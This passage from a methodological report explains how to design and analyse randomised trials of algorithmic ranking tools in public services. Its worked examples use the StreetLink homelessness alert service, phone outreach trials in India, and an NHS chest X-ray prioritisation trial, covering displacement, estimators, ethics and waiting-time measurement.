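| Never had it | 60% |
| Uses it for the first time this week | 66% |
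| Has had it since the first week | 63% |
| Had it for nine weeks and has just lost it | 57% |

The tool adds six points at first, but only three among workers who have used it for ten weeks. Workers who have just lost access to it do three points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill. A trial that compared only the first and third rows would report a gain of three points and miss both the larger initial gain and the possible loss of skill. All 274 trials in the review included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 looked for such changes. A ten-week version of the trial needs at least 20 workers, and many more for precise results.

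A switchback trial turns the tool on and off for the whole service, in an order set by lottery. This design suits a tool that reorders a queue, because all alerts stay in the same queue and everyone works in the same way at any given time. It also does not need agreement from hundreds of local authorities.

Alternating between the tool and the old system causes problems when one period ends and the next begins. Suppose the tool leaves 100 low-scored alerts unread on the last day of its period. If the old system takes the oldest alerts first, volunteers will start the control period by clearing them. Any people they find this way will count towards the tool's results, while alerts that arrive in the control period wait longer. Longer periods reduce this problem, as does excluding alerts that arrive close to a switch. Volunteers will also remember in a control week what they learned from the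 scores the week before, and a gap of a few days won't prevent that.

### Which system to compare it with

The size of the tool's effect depends on what the control group receives. Suppose teams find people in 16% of alerts when volunteers read them in order of arrival, 18% under the present system, 19.5% when volunteers read the longest descriptions first, and 20% with the tool. The tool's effect is then 4, 2 or 0.5 percentage points, respectively.

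The present system is the right control if StreetLink wants to know whether to change it. The Evaluation Task Force advises evaluators to document what "business as usual" is before a trial begins. Wilde and colleagues list what StreetLink's volunteers looked for in an alert, but not how they chose which one to read next. Someone would have to watch them for a few weeks and record how they choose. Otherwise, volunteers might improve their habits during the trial, and nobody would know what the tool had been compared with.

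First come, first served is easier to define, but it may be a weak comparison. If volunteers already pick out the most worrying alerts, making them work in order of arrival would give the control group a worse service than the present one and make the tool look better than it is. Reading the newest alerts first might be a stronger rule, since alerts go out of date within about a day.

A simple rule is the right control for testing whether machine learning is worth the trouble. The rule could use the length of an alert's description, because the alerts that StreetLink's models scored highly tended to have longer ones. Such a rule costs almost nothing, does not need retraining and is easy to explain to an outreach team. In Allegheny County, a simple rule came close to the model there on past data. If a rule did as well as the model on StreetLink's old alerts, it would make sense to put the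 rule into the trial and save the model for later.

### Hidden scores and uninformed teams

The model should also score the control alerts, but nobody should see those scores. The tool can change volunteers' decisions without changing the average referral rate. Suppose half of all alerts have high scores and half have low ones. Volunteers refer 80% of the high-scoring alerts and 30% of the low-scoring ones when they can see the scores, and 70% and 40% when they can't. The overall referral rate is 55% in both groups, so evaluators need the hidden scores to see that the tool has changed which alerts become referrals. They can also use the hidden scores to check that the lottery gave both groups a similar mix of alerts.

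Volunteers will know whether they have the tool. Outreach teams don't need to know, and it's better if they don't, because their effort affects the result and they also report it. A team that believes a computer has picked out a promising alert might search for another ten minutes, or be more willing to report an uncertain sighting as a find. Referrals should therefore look the same in both groups, with no score or label. A team could still guess if automatic referrals arrived within seconds of an alert, so the service might send all referrals at fixed times. StreetLink's old records had 24 codes for what happened to an alert. Whoever sorts such codes into "found" and "not found" should not know which group an alert belongs to.

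### Whether it is fair to withhold the tool

A volunteer could reasonably object to a trial in January because, if the tool helps teams find people sooner, every control week leaves somebody outside for another night.

One reply is that nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. The tests on old records could not show that it would find anyone StreetLink had missed. Moving some people up the queue also moves others down, so people whose alerts arrive in a tool week face a risk too. This reply gets weaker as evidence builds up, from a good trial in a similar service or from the first half of this one. It also doesn't justify giving the control group a worse service than the present one, which is a reason to be wary of imposing first come, first served.

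Another justification for having a control group is that the service is already working at full capacity. Volunteers read as many alerts as they can in either group, so the trial changes who gets attention first, not how many people get it. This is true when the tool reorders the queue in a busy month. It is not true of automatic referral, which saves hours of work, because the control group would not get that extra time. It is also not true of a trial that withholds referrals to see whether they help, unless the outreach teams are full. If they have room, the trial would leave a person on the street whom a team could have visited.

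The service can also exclude urgent cases from randomisation. StreetLink's form had a space for immediate concerns about the person, and volunteers could deal with such alerts at once in both groups. This protects people only if whoever sends the alert can see the danger. A passer-by may not realise that the person under the blankets is ill, and reports of women who hide for safety may be vague. Volunteers may also, out of kindness, mark more and more alerts as urgent until few are left in the trial. StreetLink should define "urgent" in advance and check the share of urgent alerts every week.

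Informed consent is a harder problem. HM Treasury lists it among the principles of ethical research in government, but the service cannot ask people who are asleep outside whether they consent to the order in which volunteers read about them. The Cardiff trial is a useful precedent. It uses records that local authorities already collect, and according to its ISRCTN entry, the ability to consent is a condition for interviews but not for the use of these records. A university ethics committee approved the plan. The Evaluation Task Force encourages teams to consult such a committee at the design stage, especially if they intend to withhold something.

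If withholding the tool is unacceptable, a trial can give it to everybody and randomise the encouragement to use it, for example by giving extra training to randomly chosen shifts. Suppose the training raises use of the ranked list from 40% to 70% of alerts, and raises the share of alerts that lead to a find by 0.6 percentage points. Using the list then raises that share by 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 percentage points among the alerts where the training changed whether volunteers used it. This calculation assumes that the training never puts anyone off the tool and does not improve the volunteers' work in any other way. The second assumption is difficult to guarantee.

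### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means publishing the plan, including the primary outcome and the analysis, before seeing the results. If a tool does nothing and evaluators test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Naming one primary outcome beforehand prevents the evaluators from choosing whichever of the 20 looks best afterwards.

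HM Treasury requires central government departments to enter their evaluations in the government's Evaluation Registry and describes publishing the protocol and statistical analysis plan as good practice. Researchers can still change their plans if they publish the changes. The researchers running the child protection trial in the AEA RCT Registry added a dated note in September 2022, when they were about to receive hospital records, explaining how they would use the records. They included childhood cancer as an outcome that the tool could not plausibly affect. A difference in cancer rates between the groups would have suggested a problem with the comparison. StreetLink could use urgent alerts in the same way, since they bypass the ranking.

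A precise plan would also have helped in the Evaluation Task Force's example about grants. In its made-up results, officers with the AI system reject 10% of 20,000 applications and officers without it reject 5%. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. The Task Force takes this as a sign that the system did not lead to more rejections of legitimate applications, but officers with the system rejected twice as many applications, so the same share means twice as many mistakes. If 4% of rejections were overturned, for instance, that would be 80 with the system and 40 without. Successful appeals per application received would have been a better measure.

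The plan should also state when the trial may stop early. If evaluators check the results five times during the trial and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A single check halfway through, with a very strict threshold for declaring success, adds almost nothing to that chance. The threshold for stopping because of harm can be less strict, because continuing to use a harmful tool is worse than abandoning a useless one.

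The plan should name the groups for which the evaluators will report separate results. These should include alerts about women, because results from StreetLink's models suggest that the old system may have been passing over too many of them. If one alert in ten is about a woman, the estimate for women will be about three times as uncertain as the estimate for all alerts. A trial might therefore fail to show whether teams find more women, but it could still show whether alerts about women wait longer, since every alert has a waiting time. Many alerts do not give the person's gender, and these should form a separate group.

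### A protocol for StreetLink

The plan below tests a reordered queue and leaves automatic referral for a later trial. A full version would add a sample size calculation, a plan for monitoring how staff use the tool and a table of risks, all of which appear in Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026).

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do outreach teams find more people if volunteers read alerts in order of the model's score? |
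| Unit | Two-week blocks for the whole service. In each pair of blocks, a lottery decides which comes first, the tool or the control. |
| Tool | Volunteers see the queue in order of score and make every referral decision themselves. The model does not change during the trial. |
| Control | The present reading order, written down before the trial. The model scores every alert, but nobody sees the scores. |
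| Exclusions | Urgent alerts, which volunteers handle at once in both groups, and alerts that arrive within two days of a switch. Report the results for urgent alerts separately. |
| Primary outcome | People found within seven days of an alert's arrival, per 100 alerts received. Count each person once per block. |
| Missing reports | Chase them equally in both groups. Count those still missing as "not found", then repeat the analysis without them. |
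| Other outcomes | Decision time, including the longest waits; visits that find nobody; people in accommodation after six months. |
| Separate results | Alerts about women, about men and with gender unknown; self-referrals; London and elsewhere. |
| Who knows the group | Volunteers do. Outreach teams and the staff who code outcomes do not. |
| Analysis | Compare blocks as the lottery assigned them, whether or not volunteers followed the ranking. |
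| Stopping | An independent statistician looks once, halfway. Stop for success only if p < 0.001, and for harm if teams find fewer people with the tool and p < 0.05. Pause at any time if a serious incident may be due to the ranking. |
| Approval and registration | Obtain ethics approval and publish this plan before the first block. |

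## Trials in which cases compete for limited capacity

Suppose StreetLink receives 100 alerts a day and its volunteers can review 60 of them the same day (the numbers are invented). Teams find the person in 30% of the alerts that get a same-day review and 15% of those that get a late one. A lottery assigns 50 alerts to the tool arm and 50 to the control arm. If neither arm has priority, each gets 30 same-day reviews and 20 late ones, and teams find 9 + 3 = 12 people in each. If the volunteers' screen instead shows all the tool-arm alerts first, all 50 get a same-day review, and teams find 15 people. The control arm gets the remaining 10 same-day reviews and 40 late ones, and teams find 3 + 6 = 9 people.

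The trial would show a rise from 18% to 30% in the share of alerts that lead to a find, a gain of 12 percentage points, even though the service still finds 24 people a day. The tool arm has gained three people and the control arm has lost three. This is displacement, in which some cases gain because others wait or go without. If StreetLink then used the tool for every alert, there would be no control cases left to displace and the gain would disappear. The lottery was fair, but it failed because the treatment of each alert depended on which arm the other alerts were in.

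### Keeping the arms apart

The simplest remedy is to give each arm its own queue and an equal share of the capacity, here 30 same-day reviews. The tool can then help only by choosing better among its own arm's alerts.

Suppose half of all alerts are about people who will soon move on. Teams find 40% of them after a same-day review and 10% after a late one. The other half are about people who stay put, and teams find 20% of them either way. These rates average to the 30% and 15% above. In the control arm, volunteers pick their 30 alerts at random and teams find 12 people, as before. A tool that recognised the people about to move on would put all 25 of them first, and teams in its arm would find 10 of them and 5 of those who stay put, for a total of 15.

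The service finds 15 people in the tool arm in both trials, but with separate queues the control arm stays at 12. The gain of six percentage points is real, and if the service used the tool for all 100 alerts, it would find 30 people a day instead of 24.

Separate queues work only if volunteers who finish one queue early do not help with the other, and if they spend any time the tool saves them on the tool arm. Outreach teams are harder to divide between the arms. If a team can make ten visits tonight and the tool arm's referrals arrive first, the control arm's referrals may have to wait until tomorrow.

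Another remedy is to assign whole clusters, so that cases that compete with each other are always in the same arm. The two-week blocks in the StreetLink protocol do this for both volunteers and outreach teams, except for any backlog carried over when the arm switches. Assigning areas would separate the outreach teams but not the central volunteers, who would still need to set aside fixed hours for each arm. The disadvantage of clusters is that the trial compares a few dozen blocks or areas instead of thousands of alerts.

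A trial can also measure displacement instead of preventing it, by varying the share of cases in the tool arm from day to day. One lottery sets the share for the day, and a second picks which alerts go into the tool arm. In the opening example, where the tool only moves its cases up the queue, the results would look like this.

| Share of alerts in the tool arm | Found, tool arm | Found, control arm | Difference | People found per day |
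|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | – | 24 |
| 20% | 30% | 22.5% | 7.5 points | 24 |
| 50% | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 24 |
| 80% | 26% | 15% | 11 points | 24 |
| All | 24% | – | – | 24 |

The control arm does worse as more alerts get priority, which shows displacement, and the last column shows no overall gain. Economists call this a randomised saturation design. It requires a long trial because the comparisons that matter are between days.

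### A phone programme with equal call budgets

Trials of a maternal-health programme in India show how separate queues work in practice. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers through its mMitra service. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can ring a limited number of women each week to encourage them to keep listening, and a ranking tool selects which women they ring.

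The tool counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model uses her age, income, education and other details to estimate how likely she is to be engaged next week with and without a call, depending on whether she is engaged now. The tool turns these probabilities into a score called the Whittle index, which is the reward for not calling her that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling. A high score therefore means that a call should do a lot of good. A woman at high risk of dropping out can still have a low score if a call is unlikely to help.

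*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the first large trial, which began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. In the first group, health workers called the women whom the tool ranked highest. In the second, they called women in order of enrolment. They called no one in the third group. Each of the first two groups had its own budget, on average 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach about 20% of the group. The callers did not know which group a woman was in.

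The outcome was the loss of engagement since the start, summed over the weeks, so a woman who stopped listening for four weeks counted four times. Compared with no calls, ranked calls reduced the loss by 32% (p = 0.044) and calls in order of enrolment reduced it by 5% (p = 0.74). The effect of the ranking itself is the difference between the two calling groups, and the loss was 28% smaller with ranked calls (p = 0.098). Verma and colleagues count this as significant at the 10% level, but it misses the usual 5% threshold, even with more than 7,000 women in each group.

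### Why the comparison of two rankings is noisy

*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) explains why even a very large trial can give an imprecise answer. In an ordinary drug trial, every patient in the treatment group gets the drug, but in a trial of a ranking, whether a woman gets a call depends on who else is in her arm. If random assignment puts many high-scoring women in one arm, some of them will miss a call they would have received in another. Strictly speaking, the trial therefore gives only one observation of each ranking applied to a whole group.

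Comparing two rankings is also difficult because they treat many people the same way. Suppose StreetLink compares two rankings with 5,000 alerts in each arm, and teams find the person in about 16% of them. By chance alone, the difference between the arms would have a standard deviation of about 37 finds. If the rankings disagree about only 200 alerts in each arm, and the better one raises the find rate on those by ten percentage points, its true advantage is 20 finds. Most of the noise that hides this advantage comes from the other 4,800 alerts in each arm, which both rankings would have treated the same way.

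Pooling everyone who got no priority, whichever arm they were in, would remove this noise but bias the result, because each ranking leaves out different people and the trial is supposed to measure the consequences of that difference.

### Swapping cases after the trial

Mate and colleagues instead look for participants who could have swapped arms without changing anyone's treatment. In the invented example below, arm A ranks alerts by a model's score and arm B by the number of words in the description. Each arm has five alerts and two same-day reviews. In the "Found" column, 1 means a team found the person.

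| Alert | Score | Words | Same-day review | Found | Can swap | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 60 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| A2 | 70 | 20 | Yes | 1 | No | 1 |
| A3 | 40 | 15 | No | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |
| A4 | 30 | 50 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| A5 | 20 | 10 | No | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B1 | 80 | 70 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| B2 | 50 | 40 | Yes | 0 | No | 0 |
| B3 | 30 | 25 | No | 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
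| B4 | 75 | 20 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| B5 | 10 | 12 | No | 0 | Yes | 0.5 |

The calculation starts with each arm's threshold, the lowest value at which a case received a same-day review. The threshold is a score of 70 in arm A and a length of 40 words in arm B.

Two alerts can swap arms only if they had the same treatment, so that each arm still uses exactly two same-day reviews. Each must also be on the same side of both thresholds, so that it would have had the same treatment in the other arm. A1 and B1 meet both conditions, as do the four alerts below both thresholds. A4 does not, because its 50 words would have given it a same-day review in arm B in place of B2. B4 would likewise have replaced A2 in arm A. A2 and B2 stay in their arms because they set the thresholds.

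The last step is to replace the outcome of each alert that can swap arms with the average for its group. A1 and B1 average 1, and the four low-ranked alerts average 0.5. Arm A's total falls from 4 to 3 and arm B's rises from 1 to 2, so the difference shrinks from three finds to one. The other two finds in the original difference came from A3 and A5. Neither ranking would have given these alerts priority, and both were in arm A by luck. The six alerts can be divided between the arms in 12 ways that keep the same number of reviews in each. StreetLink ran only one of these 12 possible trials, but the new estimate is the average result of all of them.

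In a trial that lasts several weeks, both conditions must hold every week. Mate and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never larger than that of the simple difference. They assume that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. The method therefore reduces noise but not displacement, and the arms still need separate capacity.

The gain in precision depends on how much the rankings overlap. Mate and colleagues simulated trials using records of tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, with 1,000 patients in each arm and a single round of treatment. When there was capacity to treat only 3% of patients, swapping reduced the typical error by 68%, which made one trial about as precise as the average of nine. With capacity to treat 25%, the error fell by 36%, and one trial was about as precise as the average of two. The paper's highest figure, one trial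 as precise as the average of 13, comes from a ten-round simulation that used the same ranking in both arms, which is the easiest case and not a trial anyone would run to choose between tools.

An older technique, which weights each participant according to how likely the other ranking was to treat them the same way, did even better at 3% but worse than the simple difference at 25%. It does not work for trials with several rounds.

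Mate and colleagues also applied their method to the 2021 phone trial. The original analysis had found that ranked calls prevented 622 engagement drops by week seven compared with no calls. The new estimate was 815. With about 1,575 calls, this raises the estimated benefit from 0.4 to 0.5 extra weeks of listening per call. Because the true number is unknown, the increase does not show that the new estimate is better, and the evidence for the method comes from the proof and the simulations. They did not report a new estimate for ranked calls against calls in order of enrolment, the comparison with the greatest doubt.

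### Comparing the top-ranked with their counterparts

The swapping method does not provide a confidence interval. Standard formulas for confidence intervals assume that participants are independent, but ranking them for a fixed number of places makes their outcomes depend on each other. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) prove that in a large enough trial the estimates still follow a normal distribution and show how to calculate its spread, which makes valid tests and confidence intervals possible.

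They also propose a simpler way to remove the noise. If the tool selects k people in its own arm, evaluators use the hidden scores to find the k people it would have selected in the control arm. Then

effect per person treated = (total outcome of the k people treated − total outcome of their k counterparts) / k

The calculation excludes everyone else. In simulations based on the phone programme, with 5,000 women per arm and calls to 20% of them, the margin of error for the effect of a call fell from 0.67 to 0.22 weeks of engagement. The usual comparison of whole arms sometimes needed groups up to ten times as large to match this precision. The usual comparison can still be more precise if people close to the cut-off have much higher outcomes than everyone else, because a small change in who makes the list then has a large effect on the totals.

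The formula works for the phone programme because a woman who gets no call is no worse off than she would be in the control arm. In StreetLink's queue, moving some alerts forward moves others back. Evaluators who looked only at the top-ranked alerts would therefore miss the losses among the alerts that were moved back.

Boehmer and colleagues used their method to re-examine a second phone trial, which had 9,000 women in three equal groups. Two groups tested different versions of the tool, each with a budget of 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the third got no such calls. The developers trained the older version's model to predict engagement as accurately as possible. They trained the newer version's model to choose the call list that would lead to the most engagement, even if some of its predictions were less accurate. The third group had 1,765 cumulative engagement drops. Compared with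 that group, the newer version prevented 560 drops and the older one 181, or about 0.31 and 0.10 per call.

The re-analysis was less decisive than these totals suggest. Over ten weeks, neither the old method nor the new one showed a clearly positive average effect of calls under the older version. For the newer version, the lower end of the confidence interval was close to zero. The effect was clear only for women called in the first few weeks, and under the older version only after adjusting for differences between the groups. Under the newer version, it was clear for these women with or without the adjustment.

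That pattern is plausible. Each calling group phoned 1,800 of its 3,000 women, so by the sixth week the women the tool predicted would benefit most had already been called. Women called that week also had less time to show an effect. However, Boehmer and colleagues looked at several groups of weeks after the trial ended, and their proofs strictly cover only the first week's calls, so the result for early calls would be worth testing again. They believe the original researchers called so many women because comparing whole arms works badly when few people are treated. With the new method, a trial could make fewer calls and have a better chance of finding an effect.

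Verma and colleagues later studied 34,453 women to find out whether the calls changed behaviour as well as listening. They compared women who got a call with women in the control group whom the tool would have chosen for one. The interviewers did not know which group a woman was in, but they completed interviews with only 1,554 of the 3,024 women they tried to reach. Among the women interviewed, 31% of the called group were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24% of the control group (p = 0.04). For iron pills, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.10).

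Verma and colleagues describe both differences as significant, along with a third result about the baby's birth weight. The evidence for iron is weak, and the survey also covered other health topics, so one or two of the results could be due to chance. The birth weight result is also hard to interpret because an answer counted as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 or more (presumably kilograms). The score therefore depends on the baby's weight as well as on what the mother knows.

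The study suggests that calls can help the women the tool selects. But because its control group got no such calls, it cannot show that the tool selects better than a simple list would. The 2021 trial remains the best evidence on that question, and its results lean in the tool's favour but are not conclusive.

### More participants with the same staff

Researchers usually make a trial more precise by enrolling more people. But if the number of staff stays the same, each participant gets less staff time, and the effect can shrink faster than the noise. The amount of service staff can provide per participant is sometimes called the operational dosage.

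Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, model a programme that supports people in taking their medicine. Participants lapse at rate λ and recover without help at rate τ. Each member of staff contacts people who have lapsed at rate μ, and a contact succeeds with probability p. With M staff and N participants in the treatment group, the effect on the share of time that people spend taking their medicine is approximately

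- (M / N) × μp / (λ + τ), if M / N is below λ / (λ + τ + μp)
- constant, if M / N is above that level

In the example, λ = 0.4, τ = 0.35, μ = 3 and p = 0.1, so the critical level is 0.38 staff per participant. Above that level, somebody is usually free when a participant lapses, so hiring more staff barely increases the effect. Below it, the effect is about 0.4 × M / N, so doubling the number of participants without adding staff halves it.

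Suppose a pilot has five staff and 25 participants in each group. According to the model, the effect is seven percentage points. A researcher who treats this effect as fixed will calculate that the full trial needs 140 people per group. If the same five staff serve all 140, the effect falls to about 1.4 points and the trial will probably miss it. With 28 staff, the larger trial would have the planned 80% chance of detecting an effect. A trial with 16 staff and only 33 people per group would have the same chance, because the staff could respond quickly and the effect would be twice as large as in the pilot.

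These figures come from a model in which all participants are alike, but the problem may also occur in real trials. Boutilier and colleagues mention a programme for heart attack patients that had no effect on whether they took their medicine. A later analysis found that patients were more likely to start taking it again if staff contacted them quickly. The speed of contact was not randomised, so this is only weak evidence that more staff would have helped.

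The relationship is a little different for a tool that reorders a queue, because ranking is useless when there is no queue. In the example with people about to move on, the tool would add 3 finds a day if volunteers could give 20 of the 100 alerts a same-day review, 7.5 if they could review 50, 6 if they could review 60, and none if they could review all 100. A result from a busy January may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in June. A trial report should state how many alerts arrived and how many the staff could handle, as well as the effect.

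### Learning while serving people in need

Evaluators sometimes want to know whether the service itself helps, for example whether giving people a home keeps them out of hospital. The standard trial would offer homes by lottery, but officials may refuse to pass over somebody in great need for a study. If every home goes to the people at highest risk, however, there is nobody similar to compare them with.

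Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for a compromise between estimating the effect of help and serving people in need. Each person's chance p of getting help rises with their need. If outcomes are equally variable among people who get help and people who don't, the noise in the estimated effect depends mainly on the average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p). The method chooses probabilities that minimize this average while staying within the budget and meeting a minimum standard for serving people in need.

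Suppose 50 people with high need and 50 with low need compete for 50 places. The last column compares the sample size needed with the size needed under an even lottery.

| Chance of a place, high need | Chance of a place, low need | High-need people served | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 1 times |
| 80% | 20% | 40 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 2.8 times |
| 99% | 1% | 49 or 50 | 25 times |

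Raising the chance of receiving priority from 50% to 90% gives priority to most of the people who need it and requires a moderately larger trial. Raising it the last few points toward 100% requires a vastly larger one.

Wilder and Welle tested the idea on Allegheny County's records of 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They could achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times the sample of a standard trial. Serving people strictly by need, then comparing those just above and just below the cut-off, required 4 to 10 times the sample and would measure the effect only near the cut-off. Because the treatment effects were simulated, the results show what the design could achieve, not whether any of the county's programmes work.

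The design also accepts the official definition of need, even if that is a risk score, which may not reflect who would benefit most. But the trial at least provides evidence about the benefit, which a strict ranking would not.

### Randomising the queue instead of the service

Many services can't give each applicant a fixed chance of help, because applicants and places both arrive over time. They put people in priority queues and serve the top queue first, in order of arrival within each queue. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) keep these rules and randomise only which queue a person joins. The person's risk score sets the probability of joining each queue.

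Suppose half the applicants for housing are at high risk and half at low risk, and there are homes for 60% of all applicants. A high-risk applicant has an 80% chance of joining the top queue and a low-risk applicant a 20% chance, so each queue holds half the applicants. Everyone in the top queue gets a home, which leaves homes for 20% of the bottom queue. A high-risk applicant's overall chance of a home is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84%, and a low-risk applicant's is 36%.

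Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, arrival time is unrelated to how they would fare with or without a home. Chance then determines which of them get one. Evaluators can compare similar people with and without a home to estimate the average effect for all applicants, as long as every type of applicant has some chance of either result. Allegheny County's fallback plan for its rental assistance, which compares callers at times with and without funds, relies on the same assumption about timing.

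The assumption may well be false. In a recession, more people apply, fewer of them get a home, and those who don't are likely to do badly for other reasons too. A simple comparison would then make housing look more effective than it is.

The lottery for the queues is still valid in that case, so evaluators can compare people by the queue they joined. Suppose that among high-risk applicants, 30% of those in the top queue become homeless within six months, against 38% of those in the bottom queue. The top queue raised the chance of a home from 20% to 100%, so the estimated effect of a home is to reduce homelessness by 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to people who would get a home from the top queue but not from the bottom one. The trial provides no estimate for the fifth of applicants who arrived when either queue would have led to a home. With more queues and risk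 groups, the estimate is a weighted average that gives the most weight to people whose chance of a home depended most on their queue.

Lee and colleagues tried the design on the records of 2,317 people in an American county's housing programme, again with simulated outcomes. Giving high-risk applicants priority reduced precision only modestly compared with a full lottery. When they made arrival times related to outcomes, the simple comparison became badly biased in some versions, especially when the design strongly favoured high-risk people but there was too little capacity to serve everyone in the top queue. The comparison by queue remained unbiased, although generally less precise.

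The comparison by queue assumes that the queue affects outcomes only by determining whether someone gets a home, and that the length of the wait makes no difference. That may be acceptable for a housing programme that measures outcomes after people have moved in. It would not work for the order in which StreetLink's volunteers read alerts, because the volunteers eventually review every alert and the tool is supposed to help by shortening the wait.

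## Decision times, sample size and length of trial

If a ranking tool works by shortening the wait for some alerts, a trial has to measure that wait. The result can depend heavily on which start and end points the evaluators choose.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a passer-by sends an alert at 10 pm on Monday (the times are invented). Under the old system, a volunteer opens it at 9 am on Tuesday and refers it 20 minutes later. With the tool, a volunteer opens it at 10.30 pm on Monday and refers it at 10.50 pm. The outreach team has already planned Monday night's round, so in both cases it goes out to search at 11 pm on Tuesday.

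| Clock | Old system | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to first view | 11 hours | 30 minutes |
| First view to decision | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Arrival to decision | 11 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Decision to visit | 13 hours 40 minutes | 24 hours 10 minutes |
| Arrival to visit | 25 hours | 25 hours |

Depending on which interval is measured, the tool has saved more than ten hours, made no difference or added more than ten hours. Timing should start when an alert arrives, because the tool cannot change when that happens. The time from arrival to decision shows how the tool affects the queue, and the time from arrival to visit is closer to what matters to the person outside.

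Other evaluators have chosen different intervals to measure. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the wait ends when a doctor first opens a scan. The plan for the child protection trial in the AEA RCT Registry was to measure the time a team spent discussing each decision, rather than waiting time, using the timestamps between cases "where the data are reliable".

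Wilde and colleagues used StreetLink's old data to calculate each local service's response time, from when it received a referral to when it reported the outcome. This measure excludes the time an alert waits for a volunteer and includes any delay in filling in the report. The time fields they list cover when an alert was created, when it was resolved and when somebody saw the person, but not when a volunteer first opened the alert or when a team visited. StreetLink would have to start recording those last two times before a trial.

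A trial in England shows how much the choice can matter. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, software sent abnormal-looking X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The table gives the median times from the X-ray.

| Clock stops at | Days without priority | Days with priority | p-value |
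|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the X-ray | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | < 0.001 |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.31 |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days | 0.84 |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 0.99 |

The researchers chose time to scan and time to diagnosis as their primary outcomes, and concluded that hospitals should not use the software to reorder the queue in this setting. They would have announced a success if they had measured only the time to the report.

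### Alerts that are still waiting

Some alerts will still have no decision when evaluators extract their data. Evaluators may be tempted to leave these alerts out because they have no decision time to average.

Suppose 100 alerts arrive in each group and the evaluators check them 48 hours later. With the tool, volunteers decided on 70 alerts after 2 hours each, but the other 30 people are still waiting because newer alerts with higher scores keep overtaking theirs. In the control group, volunteers decided on 50 alerts after 6 hours each and the other 50 after 20 hours each. The mean decision time for the decided alerts is 2 hours with the tool and 13 hours without it, but the share of all alerts decided within 24 hours is 70% with the tool and 100% without it.

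Statisticians call the waiting times of those 30 alerts censored, because the evaluators know only that each is longer than 48 hours. The usual way to include censored cases is a waiting-time curve (known in medicine as a Kaplan–Meier curve), which gives the share of alerts still undecided after each hour. Suppose volunteers decide on 40 of 100 alerts within 12 hours. Another 20 are still undecided when the data end, 12 hours after they arrived. Volunteers decide on 20 of the remaining 40 in the next 12 hours. The share still waiting after 24 hours is 60% × 50% = 30%, so the estimated share decided is 70%. Dropping the 20 censored alerts would give 60 out of 80, or 75%, and treating them as undecided at 24 hours would give 60%.

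This calculation assumes that the censored alerts would have waited about as long as the others still in the queue. That is reasonable if alerts are censored only because the data stop on a certain date. Extracting the data at least 24 hours after the last alert arrives also helps, because the share decided within 24 hours is then a simple count.

Woznitza and colleagues calculated times only for people who had the relevant event, so their comparison of times to CT left out everyone who never had a scan. Their published counts allow a comparison that includes everyone. Of the 42,833 patients X-rayed on days with priority, 1,452 (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days, against 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. The median wait among those scanned was eight days in both groups. The difference in the share scanned is larger than chance would usually produce among independent patients, but it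 may mean nothing, because the trial randomised days rather than patients and nobody planned this comparison in advance. Still, comparing waiting times only among people who had a scan could not have detected this difference.

### Shorter waits for some and longer for others

The mean decision time can hide most of a ranking's effect. One alert that volunteers forget for 30 days adds more than seven hours to the mean of 100 alerts but hardly affects the median. The median, however, would stay the same even if the slowest half of the alerts took twice as long. The full distribution of decision times is better than either. In the X-ray trial, the 25th percentile of waiting times fell from 15.8 hours to 6.6, while the 75th fell only from 99 hours to 93.1. For StreetLink, the share of alerts decided within 24 hours is a useful single figure because alerts go out of date quickly.

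If the staff work at the same speed and all alerts take equally long to read, reordering the queue leaves the average wait as it was. Mastrianni and colleagues give formulas for a queue in which one person reads the flagged cases first but always finishes the case in hand. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of the time that the reader is busy, and f the share of cases flagged. When flagged and unflagged cases take equally long, and both arrivals and reading times vary at random in the standard way, the formulas reduce to

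- average wait with no ranking = ρS / (1 − ρ)
- average wait for flagged cases = ρS / (1 − fρ)
- average wait for the other cases = ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

With a reading time of ten minutes and a quarter of the cases flagged, the waits in minutes are as follows.

| Reader busy | No ranking | Flagged | Not flagged | Average with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
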